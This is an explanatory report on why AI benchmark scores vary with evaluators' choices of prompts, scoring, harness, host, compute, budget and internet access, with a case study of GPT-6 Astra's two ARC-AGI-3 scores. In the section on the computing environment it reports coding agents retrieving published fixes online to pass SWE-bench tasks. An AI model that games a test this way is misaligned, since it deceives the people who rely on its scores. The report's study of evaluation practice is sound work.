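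The gap is about 22 points on each benchmark. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but chance typically produces a difference of about four points between samples of that size. The rest must come from how the packages present and score the task, and Li and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects without rewriting parts of the packages. Three years after the MMLU episode, reproducing a score still requires knowing the package and its version as well as the settings.

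### Picking prompts to win a ranking

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) simulated a developer who exploits this kind of instability. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search systems use these models to find relevant documents. Many of the models accept a short instruction that describes the task, and MTEB, the benchmark suite in the study, lets developers supply their own.

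Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used three language models to write instructions for each of 11 datasets. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 40 instructions per dataset, and they ran six embedding models with each one. For a typical model and dataset, the standard deviation across instructions was 2 to 6 percent of the average score, but for a few combinations it reached 30 to 45 percent.

In the mild version of the simulation, one developer picks the best prompt for its own model on each dataset while the other models keep their defaults. This lifted the model bge-large from fifth place to third. Any developer who submits a model could do this, deliberately or not.

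In the most extreme case, one party sets the prompts for every model, giving its favourite the best prompts and each of the others its worst. Any of the six models could then come first, even bge-small, which is last by default. No developer can do this on a public leaderboard where each team sets only its own prompts, but a company that tests all the models for its own launch table could. The study contains no evidence that any company does.

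Most of the six models had published scores above their median score across prompts. Selecting prompts for their scores could explain this, but so could a carefully written default prompt. On several datasets, the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of their range, so their default prompts made them look worse than they are. The study covers only models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may react differently.

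### Prompt effects that come from the scoring

Some of the variation blamed on prompts comes from scoring methods that fail to recognise correct answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second AI model compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

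This comparison changes both how the model answers and how its answers are graded, so it can't show which change matters more. A stable result also doesn't require an AI grader. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas produced rankings as consistent as the AI grader's. Probability scoring can also be the more stable method, as it was in Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA runs.

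A model's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual questions change. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers to a question were either all correct or all wrong for only 52 percent of the questions.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a scoring fault in their own experiment, described in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. Five small models averaged between 71 and 90 percent on ARC-Challenge but scored only 10 to 20 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring rule accepted the answer letter only at the very start of the response or of its last line, so it missed correct answers elsewhere. A different rule recovered most of the lost accuracy.

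In the same study, Karmakar and Chatterjee also moved the instruction away from the text that the model had to classify. On two tests with short texts, one on news topics and the other on the sentiment of film reviews, this lowered the accuracy of all five models by 6 to 47 points. It had no consistent effect on the two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers guess, but have not tested, that a model may try to continue a single sentence rather than classify it when the sentence is separated from its instruction.

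Using an AI grader introduces further design choices, such as the grader's prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) responds to Hua and colleagues that a grader may be sensitive to its own prompt, and that researchers should measure this rather than assume the grader is neutral. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions. One grader preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and another did so on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and these graders had to choose the better of two responses, which leaves more room for disagreement than comparing an answer with a known solution, as Hua and colleagues' grader did.

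### Do the results apply to current reasoning models?

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and few reasoned at length before answering. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with six open ones. It altered the prompts of popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, though this counts even a swap between two nearly equal models.

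The table shows the largest loss of accuracy within each group of alterations, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
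| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones, but their evidence is weaker for sensitivity to evaluators' free choices. The commercial models lost the most points from typos and similar damage to the wording, which tests how well they cope with messy input. Evaluators don't normally introduce typos, but they do choose the layout and framing, and changes to those lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than two points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may not apply to the way developers usually test it. Reasoning may not remove the losses, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Each configuration also ran only once, so some of the variation is sampling noise.

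*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task. Removing tools had a much larger effect, lowering the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini from 74 to 38 percent on MatSciBench, a materials-science benchmark. A model that can run calculations in software can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, which is also why the harness matters so much in tests of agents.

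Other experiments on reasoning models found little or no effect from prompts. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single configuration varied by about as much. This fits Epoch AI's observation that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

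However, a test with 198 questions can't detect small effects. If each configuration runs once, two scores must differ by about eight points to be significant, or somewhat less if the analysis compares them question by question. Epoch AI's result is good evidence against swings of tens of points, but it doesn't rule out a prompt changing the score on this benchmark by three points.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) had more statistical power, with 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Ku gave eight reasoning models three very different prompts. One just asked for the answer, another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the last allowed only a single-letter response. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8. A statistical test showed that the differences for these two models were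 smaller than two points, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find a difference. Shuffling the answer options also had no meaningful effect, but turning off the models' reasoning lowered scores by up to 8 points.

Scores this close to 100 percent leave little room for a prompt to improve them. But two small reasoning models in the same experiment scored only around 60 percent, and their scores still varied by no more than 1.5 points between prompts, though the results were too noisy to prove the prompts equivalent. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of these models' scores ranged from 53 percent with one prompt to 70 percent with another. This difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set. A developer who had used only the short exam could have picked the highest-scoring prompt and reported a 17-point gain that was mostly luck.

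*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives another example of noise on short tests. The spread of one small reasoning model's scores was 4.8 points on a mathematics competition with 30 problems, but only 0.3 points on a benchmark with 500.

Ku's experiment and Karmakar and Chatterjee's both included a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its score changed by about one point between prompts on the law-school questions but by 57 points on ARC-Challenge. The questions and prompts differed, but the scoring is a likely cause of the gap. Ku used a program that identifies the selected letter in the response, while Karmakar and Chatterjee accepted the letter only in a fixed place, a rule that works poorly for a model that reasons at length.

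Larger size alone doesn't make scores stable. Li and colleagues repeated a few of their configurations with larger versions of two of the models they tested (32 and 34 billion parameters). The gap between the best and worst scores shrank to less than seven points on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs. It grew on TruthfulQA and BBQ, reaching 63 points for the larger Qwen model on TruthfulQA. The configurations included both scoring methods, so this is further evidence that changing the scoring method can affect scores more than changing the wording.

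If the scoring recognises the answers, rewording a prompt is therefore unlikely to change a current reasoning model's score on a multiple-choice test by the tens of points seen with small models, though it could plausibly change it by a few. Faulty scoring can ruin any model's result, and switching off reasoning or tools still has a large effect. The newest models in these prompt experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so applying the results to the strongest models of late 2026 is partly extrapolation.

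Evaluators also control fewer settings than they used to. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request to set temperature, top_p or top_k. *The One-Word Census* (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models over the internet, and only 58 used it. Researchers can therefore report, in good faith, a temperature that the model never used.

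Using the same temperature for every model isn't necessarily fair, even where the setting works. Google recommends 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may hurt them on complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested two of these models on physics questions at 0.7, then repeated the test at 1.0 with a successor to the stronger model, because Google had withdrawn the original. The gap between the two scores narrowed but didn't close, and temperature may not be the only reason it narrowed.

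A few points can decide which model ranks first. *SOTA or Luck?* found that on 12 of 14 leaderboards, the data couldn't distinguish the top model from at least one other. On the instruction-following part of the benchmark LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models shared the top tier.

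## Controlled experiments on agent tests

A GPQA question takes one prompt and one answer, while an agent fixing a bug may take more than a hundred steps. At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, the tool definitions and the history so far, then carries out the action the model requests, so the evaluator's choices affect every step. Some of these choices have no counterpart in a question-and-answer test, such as what happens when the history exceeds the model's context window, how much memory the agent's computer has, and whether it can reach the internet. Small faults also have more chances to affect the result. If one request in a hundred fails and the harness doesn't retry, a run of 100 requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

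Scores also vary between runs with identical settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real bugs from open-source software. With the same model and harness, the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. By the best-of-k formula, a developer who ran such a test five times and published the best result would gain at least 1.7 points on average.

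### The harness

According to Epoch AI, switching the harness makes "up to an 11% difference" on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are percentage points, and both The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treat them as such. The Decoder describes Epoch AI's chart, in which the two models' scores in three harnesses range from about 55 to 72 percent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* also reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standardised harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

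Gaps were sometimes larger with older models. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured 33 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1, while the model's developer reported 57.6 percent with a different harness. Such gaps arose partly because some models often failed to call the tools in Brand and Denain's harness, and so failed the task.

Most comparisons of this kind run each combination of model and harness only once, so they can't distinguish the effect of the harness from the chance variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, separated the two by also re-running the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the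 harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the median comparison. Re-running the same harness also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent. Newly solved tasks mostly offset newly failed ones, so total scores changed less.

Four of the models also attempted the rest of the benchmark, 445 tasks that could be scored. The table gives the percentage solved in the first run (on 391 of these tasks for Claude Opus 5.5):

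| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9 | 93.4 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points. The clearest exception to the general pattern is Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue a response that hits the length limit. This ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts, and 33 of those failed. A higher limit raised its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. OpenCode isn't worse in general, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in it than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks over two runs.

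These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Qwen3.8-27B beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 3.5 to 8.5 points in every harness. But a launch table that used the weaker model's score from mini-SWE-agent and the stronger model's score from OpenCode would show the weaker model ahead, 71.5 to 70.1.

In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Anyone who had published only the second run would have reported a harness effect that the combined data don't support.

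Other experiments from 2026 also found that changing the harness usually had a small effect but occasionally a large one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95 percent of the tasks in every harness, so their scores had little room to differ. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) compared a simple harness with one designed for accounting work. The specialised harness raised scores by an average of 1.2 points across eight models, but it raised Grok 4.5's score by 7.5 points, enough to overtake GLM-5.2. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found differences of up to 12.7 points between models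 and no significant difference between harnesses, although its 65 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate harness effect.

Epoch AI's "up to" figures describe extreme pairings and the small averages from 2026 describe typical ones, so the two are compatible. Epoch AI also notes that the harness matters most for weaker models. But the extremes are more relevant than the average when a developer picks the harness after seeing the scores.

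The harness often affects cost more than it affects the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's scores differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The same limit on tokens or money can therefore be more restrictive in one harness than in another.

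### The interface and the hosting company

Harnesses usually reach a model over the internet through an interface that its developer or a hosting company provides. Many companies support OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so evaluators can test many models with the same code. But some developers offer only part of their models' features through it. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Both companies want customers to use their own interfaces. Even so, using Chat Completions for every model looks like equal treatment but may severely handicap some of them.

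With open models, the choice of host can matter even more. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 services. According to The Decoder, scores ranged from around 80 percent to below 40. Some services rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or took longer than ten minutes. The experiment counted persistent failures as wrong answers, so the low scores partly measure reliability. Retrying can fix some failed requests, but it doesn't help when a fault produces no error. For instance, when Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

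*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar fault at Microsoft. Artificial Analysis had tested gpt-oss-120b at high effort on a mathematics competition, and the median score was 93.3 percent at six hosts but 80 percent at Microsoft's Azure. Azure was running old software that ignored the effort setting and used medium for every request. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3 percent. The lowest score, 36.7 percent, came from a company that specialises in compressed versions of models, so its customers may not have been using quite the same model.

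These are question-and-answer tests, but the same faults can affect every step of an agent's run. Epoch AI found that hosts served new models less reliably than established ones, so the faults tend to be worst when interest in a model is highest.

### The computing environment

Anthropic began studying infrastructure noise after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded these amounts even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

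Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the score didn't change significantly, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In total, the score rose 6 points from strict enforcement to no limit.

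The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't tested models from other companies rigorously. It also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this effect.

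Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation for each task and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. It also recommends running tests on several days, and advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards until the configurations are documented and matched. However, Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores can differ by that much even when configurations are identical.

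Internet access can have a far larger effect, because the solutions to many coding tasks are public. When Liu and Han left the internet open in early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71 percent of attempts. They discarded those runs. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro by restricting internet access and removing the project history that contained the fixes:

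| Model | Open environment (%) | Restricted environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could evidently solve many of those tasks unaided. The restrictions also widened its lead over Composer from 12 to 19 points. An agent that retrieves a published answer is cheating, but the evaluator decides whether it has the opportunity.

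### Budget and reasoning effort

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest studies of agent settings. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks under standardised conditions, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. It also compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but those 21 comparisons include ties.

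This result is weak evidence that reasoning hurts. If effort made no difference, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would favour the lower setting, and chance could easily produce 21. The "high" setting for the Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the study doesn't show the effect of much larger allowances. The effect may depend on the harness too. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses, though changes that small on 45 tasks are well within the noise.

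Benchek and colleagues provide a clearer measurement of budgets. Their benchmark has 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling a company's accounts, and the score is the percentage of grading criteria that a model's answers meet. They gave five models the same tasks with spending limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task, and the harness told each model at every step how many tokens it had left. Two of the models changed places:

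| | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a $1 limit (%) | 11.8 | 47.2 |
| Score with a $50 limit (%) | 55.2 | 51.9 |
| Average spending with a $50 limit | $32.36 | $5.25 |

With a $1 spending limit, Muse Spark led by 35 points. Claude Fable 5's tokens are expensive, so a dollar bought very few, and it scored zero on 38.8 percent of the tasks. With a $50 limit, Claude Fable 5 led by about 3 points but cost six times as much. Either developer could truthfully claim that its model is better at accounting by choosing the limit and leaving it out of the table.

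Setting an equal limit for every model also requires choosing a unit. A limit in dollars favours models with cheap tokens, while a limit in tokens favours models that write concisely. Kapoor and colleagues identified the models with the best accuracy for a given budget on each of eight benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three benchmarks when they measured the budget in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars. A ranking by cost can also reverse when prices change, even if the models stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80 percent after its release.

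Rankings in question-and-answer tests can also depend on the token limit, because tight limits penalise models that reason at length. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models school mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. With 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20b by 62 percent to 49. With 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored 92 percent and the runner-up, Qwen-3 32B, scored 80.

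Agents often use more tokens on harder tasks, so low scores on long runs don't necessarily mean that the extra tokens were wasted. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that coding agents' results improved with token use at first, then flattened or declined, and concluded that many long runs waste their budget on repeated exploration and failed repairs, but task difficulty could also contribute to this pattern. Benchek and colleagues separated the effect of the token limit from that of task difficulty by running the same tasks under every limit. Raising the limit improved scores, although within any one limit the tasks that used more tokens tended to have lower scores. However, three models did slightly worse with no limit than with a limit of 5 million tokens, perhaps because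 a visible limit pushes a model to commit to an answer.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

An evaluator who wants a fair comparison can put every model in the same harness or give each model the harness that suits it best. The maintainers of SWE-bench take the first approach in a separate ranking, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also uses one basic command-line harness for all models, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Sharing a harness prevents developers from gaining an advantage through a better one and lets outsiders repeat the test.

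A common harness can still favour some models because, as Brand and Denain point out, developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one harness's runs lost as much as 29 points in another. Models may also perform below their ability in a simple harness. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, computing environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. The upgraded harness includes file-editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, which should reduce the advantage of models trained on either one.

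Liu and Han's results on the 45 hardest tasks illustrate how the choice of a common harness can change which model ranks higher. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 tasks over two runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview solved 22.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. With so few tasks, part of this reversal may be chance, but both comparisons would usually be considered fair because each ran the two models in the same harness.

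Giving each model its best harness shows which complete system performs best, which customers buying a coding product may care about more than the model alone. It doesn't show how much of a lead comes from the model, and the result depends on how much work went into each harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, finds that developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified exceed the best open-source results by 2 to 4 points (80.9 versus 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5). The survey attributes the gap to proprietary harnesses, but differences of that size also occur between repeated runs of the same setup, and publishing the best of several runs would produce the same pattern.

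Tuning a harness can also make it better at the benchmark without making it better at the work the benchmark represents. An engineer can adjust the instructions, the tools and the rule for when to stop until the score rises, and some of those changes will help only on the benchmark's tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that harnesses designed for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. Such specialisation can be useful, since a customer may also want a specialised tool. But one harness in the official code for a customer-service benchmark included actual benchmark tasks among its worked examples, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. Testing a harness on new tasks that its engineers never saw would show how much of a gain carries over.

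The most informative design is to run every model in several harnesses, with repeats, as Liu and Han did. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all three of their harnesses, so its lead doesn't depend on which of the three is used. This design is expensive because each added harness requires another full set of runs. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on a single web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000, and left it out.

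## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested the model on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one and 99.9 percent in the other. Both organisations published their settings, so outsiders can trace how the harness changed the score and how the higher figure was used in unfair comparisons.

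### The games and the efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games, described in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it must work them out by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The foundation has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and reserves a final 55 for a competition.

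The score measures how few actions a player needs compared with people. For each level, let h be the median number of actions among the human testers who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person therefore gets 25 percent for the level, and the foundation stops a model that reaches five times the human number. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

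Later levels carry more weight, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on. A model that completes the first three levels of a six-level game at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29 percent, for that game. The final score is the average over all games. The best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

### What the official harness threw away

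The foundation originally announced that it would test models without a harness, giving each one the same short prompt and no tools. It chose this after hiring researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and trying those harnesses on the others. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the harness designers.

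This setup was also a harness, because some program still has to send the grids to the model and carry out its actions. The foundation now calls it the Standard harness. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, scored only 7.8 percent with it on the semi-private set. This puzzled OpenAI because Sol had beaten much longer video games, so it looked at what the model could see on each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what it found.

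On each turn, the model reasoned privately, then wrote a short reply that ended with an action. The harness carried out the action and added the reply and the new grid to the history, but discarded the private reasoning. If the model worked out that touching a blue block opens a door, but replied only "move left", the history on the next turn would show the move without the reason for it, and the model would have to interpret the game again from the beginning.

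The harness also limited the history to 175,000 characters by dropping the oldest messages. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters as text, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. People need far more moves than that to finish many of the games. *Schema* (2026), a study of a more elaborate harness, gives a human baseline of 1,339 actions for one public game. A model that loses its earlier findings has to explore again, and the squared formula penalises the extra moves heavily.

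OpenAI changed both behaviours by using two settings in its newer Responses interface. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one turn to the next. Compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, use both settings. On the 25 public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

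OpenAI ran this test itself and stood to gain from a higher score, but the foundation soon confirmed in its own tests of Astra that the harness had a large effect.

### The September results

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports the model's scores on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort. Like OpenAI's July setup, the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

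| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

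Chance can't explain the gap. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run per result, but with 55 games, repeating a test that scored 62.7 percent would typically change the score by no more than 6 or 7 points. The lowest of the six adapter scores is also 34 points above the highest Standard score. The adapter was cheaper at every effort level, and ARC Prize reports that adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster overall.

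The adapter raised the model's score by more than 61 points even with reasoning effort set to none (bottom row), when the model should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain may therefore have come from compaction or some other difference between the interfaces. The foundation can't check because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders see the preserved state.

In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, this harness partly tests how well a model takes notes in its replies.

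### How 99.9 came to stand beside 7.8

OpenAI's launch table had a single row for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9 percent for Astra, 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI said in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. The footnote didn't mention that the other two scores came from the foundation's harness. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had shown that changing the same two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

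The comparison spread quickly. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8 without mentioning the harness. Other journalists avoided the mistake. The day after the launch, Buntz (2026) reported both scores and led with the lower one in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 against Sol's 7.8, since both scores come from the Standard harness and the same games. OpenAI's table shows a 92-point gap between the two models, but 37 of those points come from giving Astra the adapter. The gap is 55 points when both models use the same harness. That is still a huge improvement, though Astra's score is eight times Sol's rather than thirteen times.

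Using the adapter for both models would be equally fair, but ARC Prize lists no such score for Sol. If the two settings had tripled Sol's semi-private score, as they did its public score, Sol would have reached about 22 percent and Astra's lead would have been around 77 points. The table in OpenAI's announcement thus overstated the lead that the published data support, but Astra would probably have won by a wide margin in any harness applied equally to both models.

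The comparison with Claude Opus 5 has another flaw. OpenAI's table shows each model's best score at any effort level, but the foundation tested Astra at six levels and Opus 5 only at high effort. It had little time to test Opus 5 before its launch, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At high effort in the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. Even this comparison is inexact, because "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning at the two companies.

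The comparison with humans also depends on the harness. OpenAI's announcement quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. That figure comes from the adapter run at maximum effort.

### Is the minimal harness neutral?

The foundation supports the Standard harness because it gives every model the same information through the same simple interface and makes each one decide for itself what to write down. It also believes a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra scored 62.7 percent six months after leading models had scored below 1 percent, which suggests that the test is hard but not impossible.

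OpenAI argues that a model should be tested in the conditions it was trained for. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from summaries, and its customers use them that way. When a test discards the reasoning, the models face a handicap they would never face in ChatGPT or Codex. Discarding it also complicates the comparison with people, since human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

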